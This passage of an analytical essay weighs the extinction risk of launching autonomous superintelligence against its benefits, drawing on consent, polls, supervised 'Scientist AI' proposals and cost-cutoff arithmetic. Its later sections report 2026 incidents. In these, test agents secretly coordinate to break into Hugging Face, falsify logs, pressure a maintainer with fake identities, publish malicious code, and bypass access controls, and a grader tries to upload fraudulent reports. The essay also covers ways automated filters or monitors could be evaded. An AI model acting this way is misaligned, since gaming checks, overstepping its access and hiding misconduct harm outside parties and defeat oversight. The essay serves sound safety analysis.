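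However, the limits apply to a single person's chance of dying. If everyone on Earth faced separate risks of one in 100,000, about 80,000 people would die and everyone else would survive. A one-in-100,000 chance of extinction has the same expected death toll, but it also endangers every later generation. Anyone who thinks extinction would be bad for reasons beyond the deaths it causes should want a lower limit for it.

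Even a generous limit would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need evidence that a launch met it. Hansson estimates that studies of common deadly diseases can miss a one-in-100 increase in lifetime risk. Regulators who want to keep a chemical's risk below one in 100,000 therefore cannot wait until they detect harm. They can instead apply a safety factor, such as allowing only a thousandth of the smallest dose with a detectable effect. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent, since a much weaker AI is a different system and may behave differently.

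Proposed AI rules may also set thresholds for the severity of harm. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a polemic against the industry, describes a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks an AI should be permitted to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for one regulatory power need not make smaller harms lawful. The more important problem is that extinction would exceed any severity threshold, so a regulator would still have to decide how probable it must be before a launch becomes unacceptable.

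### What could count as consent

If everyone agreed to the launch, the objection would disappear. Hansson thinks that requiring actual consent from everyone is unworkable as a general rule for risk. Neighbours could veto each other's driving and coal fires, which would lead to what he calls "a society of stalemates". But that result comes from applying the rule to countless small dangers, and a veto reserved for risks of extinction would not affect driving or heating. With eight billion people, though, somebody would always object, so the veto would block every launch that carried such a risk, and the lost benefits could be enormous.

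Philosophers therefore often ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Rawls imagined them choosing rules without knowing who they would turn out to be. In the imaginary launch, someone who decided by her average prospects would accept, because she could expect to gain 12 years, while someone who guarded against the worst outcome would refuse, because everybody could die at once. Hansson notes that philosophers have never agreed on which decision rule people in this position would use. A developer who claims that humanity would consent under such conditions has probably assumed that everyone shares his own attitude to risk.

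People's use of AI is even weaker evidence of consent. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A person who uses a chatbot to draft an email has agreed to its terms of service, but not to the launch of a far more powerful successor. Even if she had agreed to that, her consent would mean little, because she would face the same danger if she wrote the email herself.

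A vote would at least let people say directly whether they accept the risk. Democracies often let majorities impose risks on minorities, as when they raise a speed limit. But the losers can campaign to lower it again, and the courts protect some of their rights in the meantime, whereas nobody could reverse a failed launch. In the imaginary case, the 70% who would gain could outvote the 30% who would lose, so the people whose gains were in dispute could decide the matter in their own favour. Children could not vote, although many of them would have the most years to lose. An American referendum would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

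Public buy-in is a looser standard that requires broad support but not unanimity, and polls suggest that developers lack it in the United States. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Asked what should happen next, 48% wanted a pause in development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the pause option described AI as already good enough, while the option to continue mentioned the important benefits that more advanced AI could bring.

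Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 43% in the same poll would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would accept risks to keep the lead. Opinion is thus closer to evenly divided when caution could mean falling behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another poll from that month, finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances.

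None of these reported questions was about what chance of extinction people would accept for a stated benefit, so the answers cannot confirm Haggstrom's guess that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. A better survey would describe the benefit, vary the risk from one in a million to one in ten, and tell respondents whether they could have the same benefit later at a lower risk. It would also report the answers by age, because young people, who have the most years to lose, may well be the least willing to accept the risk. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov found that 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

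Opinions can also change quickly. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A patient can withdraw her consent until the operation begins, but a developer who relied on an old poll for consent could miss that people had changed their minds.

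Consent also has to be informed, and people would not agree about what they were accepting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, three times their median. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard, who had chosen to attend, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand. Hansson adds that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty, but can still reasonably refuse to let somebody pull the trigger while it is pointed at his head.

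PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, lists a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. The makers of an untrustworthy system, by definition, cannot prove this. PauseAI has an interest in choosing favourable polls, and the pollsters asked about proving safety without mentioning any drawbacks. Still, the result gives developers no grounds to claim that the British public has agreed to the risk.

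### People who did not agree to wait

Defenders of building can argue that waiting also lacks consent. Nobody asked the 170,000 people who die every day whether humanity should wait for a safer superintelligence. If a launch could have saved them, a government that forbids it has made a fatal decision on their behalf. If the young could veto a launch and the dying could veto a delay, neither would be allowed, so consent alone cannot settle which should happen.

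The usual answer is that killing is worse than failing to save. Suppose a company has a drug that would cure most of a town's sick people but has a 5% chance of poisoning everyone who takes it. The company may offer the drug to volunteers, but it may not put it in the water supply, even though some patients the drug would have cured will then die. The disease kills those patients, whereas the company would kill the people it poisoned. Launching the AI is like putting the drug in the water supply, because the developer cannot limit the danger to people who have chosen to accept it.

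The company would be responsible for any deaths the AI caused, even if the AI acted on its own and against its makers' wishes. The makers of an untrustworthy system know they cannot show that it will stay within its authorised scope. If they release it anyway, they are to blame for the harm it does, just as someone who releases a tiger in a crowded street is to blame for the people it attacks. The system's autonomy does not excuse them, because it is the reason the system is dangerous.

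The distinction is less helpful to a government that bans the launch. Blocking an injured man's ambulance is much closer to killing him than failing to drive him to hospital is, and a ban looks like blocking the ambulance. But if the ambulance's only route runs through a crowd, the police may stop it even though the patient will die, because he has no right to a rescue that endangers people who haven't agreed to it. The government's defence therefore depends on the young person's right not to have the risk imposed on them, and the stronger that right is, the easier the ban is to justify.

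Most people who distinguish causing a death from failing to prevent one also think that large enough numbers can outweigh the distinction. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If a successful launch would prevent all deaths from the first day, a delay of about six and a half years would lead to as many deaths. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, the break-even delay rises to about 64 years. So the distinction can justify waiting for decades, but it cannot by itself justify never launching.

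These figures overstate the benefit of launching, because new treatments would take years to reach everyone and could not prevent every death. They also include only people alive now and leave out any other risk of extinction while the world waits. The reply is strongest if the dangerous system is the only possible source of the cures. A dying patient's strong claim to medicine does not include a claim to get it from a particular machine. Similarly, if the ambulance driver could reach the hospital by a road that avoids the crowd, he would have to take it, even if it were somewhat slower.

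## The argument for taking the gains without the autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, believes that AI can speed up science by predicting and explaining things without acting on its own, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Defenders of a launch usually compare it with a world that has no advanced AI, which Bengio considers a false choice. If he is right, a developer has to show that the autonomy, not just the AI, is worth the risk.

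### What the proposals would permit

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, grades systems by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. In the simplest systems, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. In others, it chooses between paths a programmer wrote, or picks a tool and its inputs. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it beyond any limits people set beforehand.

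Mitchell and her colleagues oppose only this last kind. With all the others, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. To warn against giving up that control, the researchers cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

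In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) care more about who sets the goals. They accept systems that pursue objectives people give them, including systems that adapt to their surroundings. They object to a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They leave the form of oversight to developers and others in each field, and they refuse to set a date after which full autonomy would be acceptable.

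Both proposals would still permit some untrustworthy systems. An agent could work for a week with tools its developers supplied, on a goal its owner chose, without anyone approving any of its steps. It would not be fully autonomous by either paper's definition, however untrustworthy it was. Adewumi and colleagues partly concede the point, since they regard weapons that only adapt to their surroundings as an existential threat if nobody oversees them. Whether a person or a reliable check can stop a system's most dangerous actions matters more for extinction risk than whether the system is fully autonomous.

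*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, so taking away any one of these removes most of the danger. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can barely move, and so has little ability to act on the world.

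Bengio and colleagues would therefore permit two kinds of system. The first, a narrow agent, has goals and can act, but has knowledge of only one subject. It might drive a car or operate a robotic drug-discovery laboratory. They think such agents could be safe enough if their abilities are limited, although several might collude. The second, which they call a Scientist AI, has broad knowledge but no goals and almost no ways of acting.

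### How a Scientist AI would work

Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writing, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Either step could produce goals nobody intended. Chatbots can pick up human drives such as self-preservation through imitation, and the rewards can encourage flattery or deception. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. Its world model would generate theories about what caused the data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

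*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. A Scientist AI would record that the company said this, and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question. It could then consider accident reports and the company's interest in selling the product before giving a probability that the product is safe.

A Scientist AI would also take every plausible theory into account. It would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is, with every extra bit needed to state a theory halving its starting probability. Suppose two equally short theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well, but one implies that the drug is harmless and the other that it kills one patient in ten. A Scientist AI would report a 5% risk of death, while a system that settled on the first theory would report no risk.

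Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to discourage hidden agendas too. A theory with ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing some goal would start out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without them. They admit that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

In scientific work, the AI would suggest the experiment that best distinguishes between competing theories. If one theory is that a faulty protein causes a disease and another is that a virus does, blocking the protein would reveal more than counting the patients' symptoms again. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the AI would revise its theories. It could do this without having its own goal of finding a cure or being able to order chemicals.

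A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm under each plausible reading of the safety rules. The guardrail would block the patch if the risk exceeded a limit that people had chosen. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. With a good enough guardrail, an agent could work for long stretches without a person approving each step, so their proposal leaves room for some autonomy.

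It is unclear whether anyone can build such a system at the necessary scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories, with networks much smaller than the leading models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team Bengio led at his non-profit LawZero, gives a mathematical argument that a predictor trained this way would not choose its answers to bring about particular outcomes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the training never rewards the system for the real-world effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers.

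That is a reason to fund the research, but the argument depends on conditions that a large network trained on a limited budget may not meet. The argument also doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be as good at science as the agents it is supposed to replace.

### What autonomy adds

The cutoff is 1 − A/V, where V is the value of success and A the value of the best alternative. The highest cutoffs come from treating life without advanced AI as the alternative. If people could have supervised or narrow systems instead, A must include the value of everything those systems would provide. Then only the extra value of autonomy counts in favour of the extra risk.

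In the earlier example, life without AI scores 100 and success scores 200, so the cutoff is 50%. Suppose 80% of the gain survives without autonomy. Supervised AI then scores 180, and the cutoff falls to 1 − 180/200, or 10%. A launch with a 30% extinction risk would score 140, better than no AI but much worse than supervised AI.

If a share f of the gain survives without autonomy, and the supervised systems carry no extinction risk of their own, the new cutoff is

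(1 − f) × the old cutoff

The same rule applies to Bostrom's and Jones's cutoffs. The Jones figures here assume a curvature of 2.

| Gain from the launch | None survives | Half survives | 80% survives | 95% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life | 97.1% | 48.6% | 19.4% | 4.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth and mortality halved | 29% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
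| Jones: 10% growth alone | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Supervised systems would carry some risk in practice. A terrorist might use one to design a pathogen, for instance. If the supervised path in the worked example had a 2% extinction risk, it would be worth 0.98 × 180 = 176.4, and the cutoff for the autonomous system would rise from 10% to 11.8%.

Keeping 80% of the extra growth preserves more than 80% of its value, because the last few points of growth add little to well-being. If supervised AI provided 80% of the increase from 2% to 10% in Jones's second model, growth would be 8.4%, and the cutoff risk for the autonomous version would be about 0.4%. If supervision halved the increase, leaving growth at 6%, the cutoff would be 1.2%. Someone who wants AI mainly to get rich therefore has little reason to accept a large risk of extinction to do so slightly faster.

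The 80% is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies by use. An answer to a chemistry question loses little if a person reads it before acting on it, whereas a self-driving car that asked permission before every turn would be useless. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* finds no clear benefit in full autonomy, which would put the share close to 100%. This seems too strong, since the same paper says that systems become more helpful as they need less guidance, and also more efficient if they are accurate.

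### How large the gains are

The cutoff also depends on how much AI is worth in total, which the finances of AI companies measure poorly. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic recently became the first AI laboratory to go public, which made many of its employees rich. But a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and revenue is only what customers pay. If a hospital pays $1 million for software that saves it $5 million, the seller's revenue leaves out $4 million of the benefit. If two rival shops each spend $1 million on AI advertising and keep the same customers, the seller earns $2 million and nobody else is better off. Total revenue also doesn't separate what customers would pay for supervised AI from what they pay for autonomy.

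Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, or $1.25 million for each person alive. At $10 million per statistical life, that would compensate people for a 12.5% risk of death. If they could have 80% of the money without autonomy, autonomy would add only $250,000 each, enough to compensate them for a 2.5% risk. These figures are very rough. Poorer people pay less for safety than Americans do, which would raise both percentages, but diminishing marginal utility would lower them.

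Workplace records give more direct evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). Developers could spend as much as they liked on AI tools.

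The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company might explain part of this rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimate that by April 2026, AI had raised output 46% above what it would otherwise have been. Developers gained about 12% when they first used the tools, and the rest came with further use.

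The company did not assign the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Output rose by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in older parts, and the 12% could be due to chance. The company's unlimited budget and enthusiasm for AI also made it an unusually favourable setting, and He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

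The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and each developer produced about twice as many new features, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study doesn't measure what the extra code achieved, and customers may not want the additional features.

Even a large gain in one occupation adds little to economic growth. If work that accounts for 5% of the economy's costs became 46% more productive, total output would rise by about 2%, a one-time gain equal to an ordinary year's growth. Raising growth from 2% to the 10% that Jones assumes would require another gain of that size every three months.

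Predictions of AI-driven growth range from Jones's recent simulations, in which people would barely notice the acceleration for 75 years, to Growiec and Prettner's 20 to 30% a year. The acceptable risk varies much less than the growth rate. With a curvature of 2, the cutoff in Jones's second model is 1.5% if AI raises growth to 3% a year and 6.3% if it raises growth to 30%.

Growiec and Prettner may be right that the fastest growth requires autonomy. But if supervised AI could produce 10% growth and autonomous AI 30%, the extinction-risk cutoff for choosing autonomous AI would still be only 1.5%, because either one would deliver most of what wealth can add to well-being.

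### Whether people can keep up

Supervision works only if people have time for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

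On these figures, output per developer doubled, but the number of changes that a person commented on rose by only about an eighth. If the company had required a person to comment on the same share of changes as before, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, each developer could have merged roughly 24 changes a month instead of 44. Careful human review of this kind of work could therefore take away far more than a fifth of the gain.

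Other evidence shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. This gap disappears when the study weights its figures by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users account for much of it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that combined human and AI work closed without explicit review.

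Adewumi and colleagues respond to the charge that people are a bottleneck by warning that removing them would make people redundant and reduce their control over their own lives. That is a good reason to keep people involved in their work, but it won't persuade a patient who may die waiting for a human reviewer.

A better reply is that people don't need to approve every step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all will take more than 33 hours. If a reliable filter sends a person only the 20 most consequential steps, approving those will take 40 minutes. The software company moved in this direction when it relied more on automated review, and He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo.

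That result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, though counting undone changes is a crude measure that can miss serious defects. It is much weaker evidence that the filter would stop an agent trying to get a harmful change past it. The filter might catch 99% of accidental bugs and still miss the one piece of code the agent had disguised. If the filter is itself an AI with hidden goals, it might even help the agent. Bengio's proposal for a guard without goals is meant to solve this problem, so how much people can safely delegate depends on whether such a guard works.

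### Whether medicine needs autonomous research

Although slower economic growth may do little harm, more people die when medical progress is slower. A system that designed and ran its own experiments day and night might find treatments much sooner than a laboratory where people carry out each one. If so, giving up autonomy would lose a larger share of AI's value in medicine than elsewhere, and Bostrom's very high cutoffs depend on medicine.

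Bengio has said that a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people with bioweapons. This is plainly right if the deaths are certain, but someone who defends launching the AI is weighing only a chance of them. The stronger argument is that AI has already advanced biology without being an agent. Bengio and colleagues cite predicting how proteins fold as the best-known example. They add that narrow agents could operate laboratory robots without the general knowledge that makes an agent dangerous.

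Protein folding was unusually well suited to AI, however, because it was well defined and scientists already had many solved examples to learn from. Someone trying to stop ageing also has to work out which questions to ask. A Scientist AI could in principle help with this by proposing theories and experiments, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

The medical value of autonomy depends on how many years it would save. Suppose autonomous research would find a treatment for ageing in two years and supervised research in six, and that trials and production would take another ten either way. The treatment would arrive in 12 years instead of 16. At today's rate, about 250 million people would die in those four years, about as many as the expected deaths from a 3% risk of extinction. So even if the treatment could have saved all of them, and only people now alive counted, saving four years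 would justify at most about three percentage points of extra extinction risk.

A longer delay would justify accepting more risk. If supervised research took 40 years longer, the same calculation would give a cutoff of about 31%, and if it could never find the treatment, the cutoff would be close to Bostrom's original one. The medical case for autonomy therefore needs evidence that people working with non-autonomous AI would be decades slower.

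### Whether the limits would last

Limits on autonomy may not last under competition. Reviewers at the software company were soon approving many changes without comment, even though the company was not racing anyone to superintelligence. Laboratories and armies that fear falling behind would have a much stronger reason to remove human checks.

A Scientist AI would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, acting on the answer and feeding back the result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise says its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want regulation and international treaties. They hope countries will agree to these more readily if safer systems already provide many of the benefits.

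The chance that the limits will fail doesn't by itself justify launching now. Suppose that in the worked example, where supervised AI is worth 180, an autonomous launch carries a 12% extinction risk and so is worth 176. If there is an even chance that the limits will fail and somebody will launch the same system autonomously anyway, keeping it supervised is worth 178, which is still better. The two choices would be equal only if the limits were certain to fail.

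The answer changes if whoever breaks the limits would be more reckless. If their launch carried a 15% risk, it would be worth only 170, and launching now would be better once the chance of the limits failing exceeded 40%. A developer who uses this argument needs to show both that the limits will probably fail and that its own system is safer than the one that would replace it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that humanity may eventually need its own agentic superintelligence to defend against a rogue one. They would first use a Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build such an agent safely. An untrustworthy agent would be a poor choice for that research because it could propose a design with a back door that people would miss.

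## How untrustworthy the systems are and how likely extinction is

Every cutoff so far has to be compared with p, the extinction risk. There are no past launches from which to estimate p, but there is now plenty of evidence on whether today's autonomous systems stay within the limits their makers set.

### What the systems did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.)

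The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

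The agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. At the height of the attack, the great majority of the agents using the message board were taking part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

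The setting was unusual because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the models had reduced safeguards. METR's investigators also had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

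In the same month, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* records 19 such actions across ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

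AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' misuse filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional.

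Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these counts are not strong evidence of a large difference between the models.

The break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

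The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

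Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. That is a reasonable account of how each incident began, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing. Three incidents in three different tests are also too few to show that newer models behave better.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about 0.004%. The two organisations set different tasks, gave the models different access and counted different things, so their results don't give a general rate of misconduct.

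More cases came to light in the autumn. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems, and Google and Meta, like Anthropic, traced incidents to test environments left connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's public list had 19 cases by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In the most recent, an AI that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports.

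On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An American minister passed on speculation that superintelligence had caused a series of computer outages in November, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, such as a software bug and a router installation.

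Outsiders often cannot tell whether a flawed test or the model's own behavior caused an incident. The security firm Manifold, which has a commercial interest in the subject, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

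These cases are enough to call the systems untrustworthy, and in several the makers wrongly believed the systems could not reach outsiders. But the reported damage was stolen data and compromised computers, which is far less serious than human extinction.

### From misconduct to extinction

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the danger by dividing it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. He estimates a more than 10% chance that AI systems will take power away from humanity by 2070.

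Extinction depends on a similar chain of conditions. A system must be capable enough to overpower humanity, have enough freedom to act, and have aims that conflict with human survival. People must then fail to correct it in time, and the catastrophe must kill everyone.

Today's AI systems are nowhere near capable enough to cause human extinction. Anthropic's models got into computer systems through weak passwords and other basic faults. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be survivable. But a superintelligence would be far more capable than any such swarm, so someone deciding whether to launch one should probably assume it would be capable of causing extinction.

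AI systems have easily gained the freedom to act. AISI gave it to them on purpose, Anthropic gave it to them by accident, and OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to deny it. Customers will also want to give agents this freedom, since an agent that can't send email, spend money or run code isn't much use as a worker.

The evidence about aims is mixed. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, but a system can be dangerous without hating people. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and not being switched off, because they help it achieve its other goals. In July, the goal of getting a passing score was enough to lead agents to seek access, allies and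 ways to alter their records. A far more capable system with a larger goal might find it useful to get rid of anyone who could interfere.

Still, breaking into a website is far less serious than killing people. Many students who cheat in exams would never hurt anyone, and an AI might likewise ignore small rules but respect important ones. Whether it does could depend on how developers train it. Forlini quotes Bengio's view that OpenAI's agents may have learned to cheat because automated graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training.

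People have corrected the systems every time so far, but often slowly. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. Anthropic discovered in July what a model had done in April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These delays are tolerable when a system is weak, but a superintelligence could use three months to make itself impossible to stop. Developers who penalise only the misconduct they detect may also teach a system to hide misconduct better.

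Even a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would not be extinction, because it would leave eight million survivors. Vold and Harris note that experts think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction, partly because it would be more likely to do so through its after-effects than by killing everyone directly. An AI could be more thorough because it could search for survivors, or it might make the planet uninhabitable while using it for something else. But an AI in secure control of the world might have no reason to kill a few million people who posed no threat.

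Suppose a developer takes capability for granted and gives the other four steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The extinction risk is then about 5%. Here is how it changes if every probability moves by ten percentage points:

| | Room to act | Harmful aims | Not corrected | Kills everyone | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points lower | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.8% |
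| Ten points higher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10.8% |

Nobody knows any of these probabilities to within ten percentage points, so the method gives a range whose highest estimate is more than six times its lowest. The method is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who both think AI will probably have harmful aims may estimate very different risks because one expects people to notice and fix the problem.

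The method also gives the wrong answer if people forget that each probability depends on the earlier steps. Suppose the developer thinks making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the extinction risk is 28%. If it is easy, they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the risk is almost zero. Averaging the two probabilities for each step and multiplying the results gives 4.8%, as in the middle row of the table. But the actual risk is the average of 28% and almost zero, which is about 14%. If a system turns out to have harmful aims, that is strong evidence that safety is hard, so the later steps are much more likely than they seemed at the start.

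### Doubts about the whole chain

Some sceptics doubt that anyone has shown the chain to be likely. Vold and Harris set out the classic argument for it. Its premises include instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. The conclusion is that it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

Vold and Harris do not try to attach a probability to that conclusion. If intelligence and goals are independent, a superintelligence could have terrible goals or good ones. Developers also train systems towards the goals they want rather than picking goals at random, although the results can be imperfect. The argument is therefore a reason to investigate the danger, but it cannot by itself support an estimate of 5% or 50%.

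Vold and Harris also consider doubts about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Bengio once speculated that all forms of intelligence might run into a "wall-of-complexity", and the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that each improvement might bring smaller gains or the necessary resources might run out. Vold and Harris reply that a defender of the argument needs at least a non-zero chance that there will be no such obstacles. That chance would show that an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. If progress were slower, people might still build a superintelligence eventually, but they would have more time to find and correct its faults.

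Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, doubts that AI is the right thing to worry about. He treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure, and vulnerability. In the usual scenarios, the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and he knows of no AI safety researchers who have established the answer.

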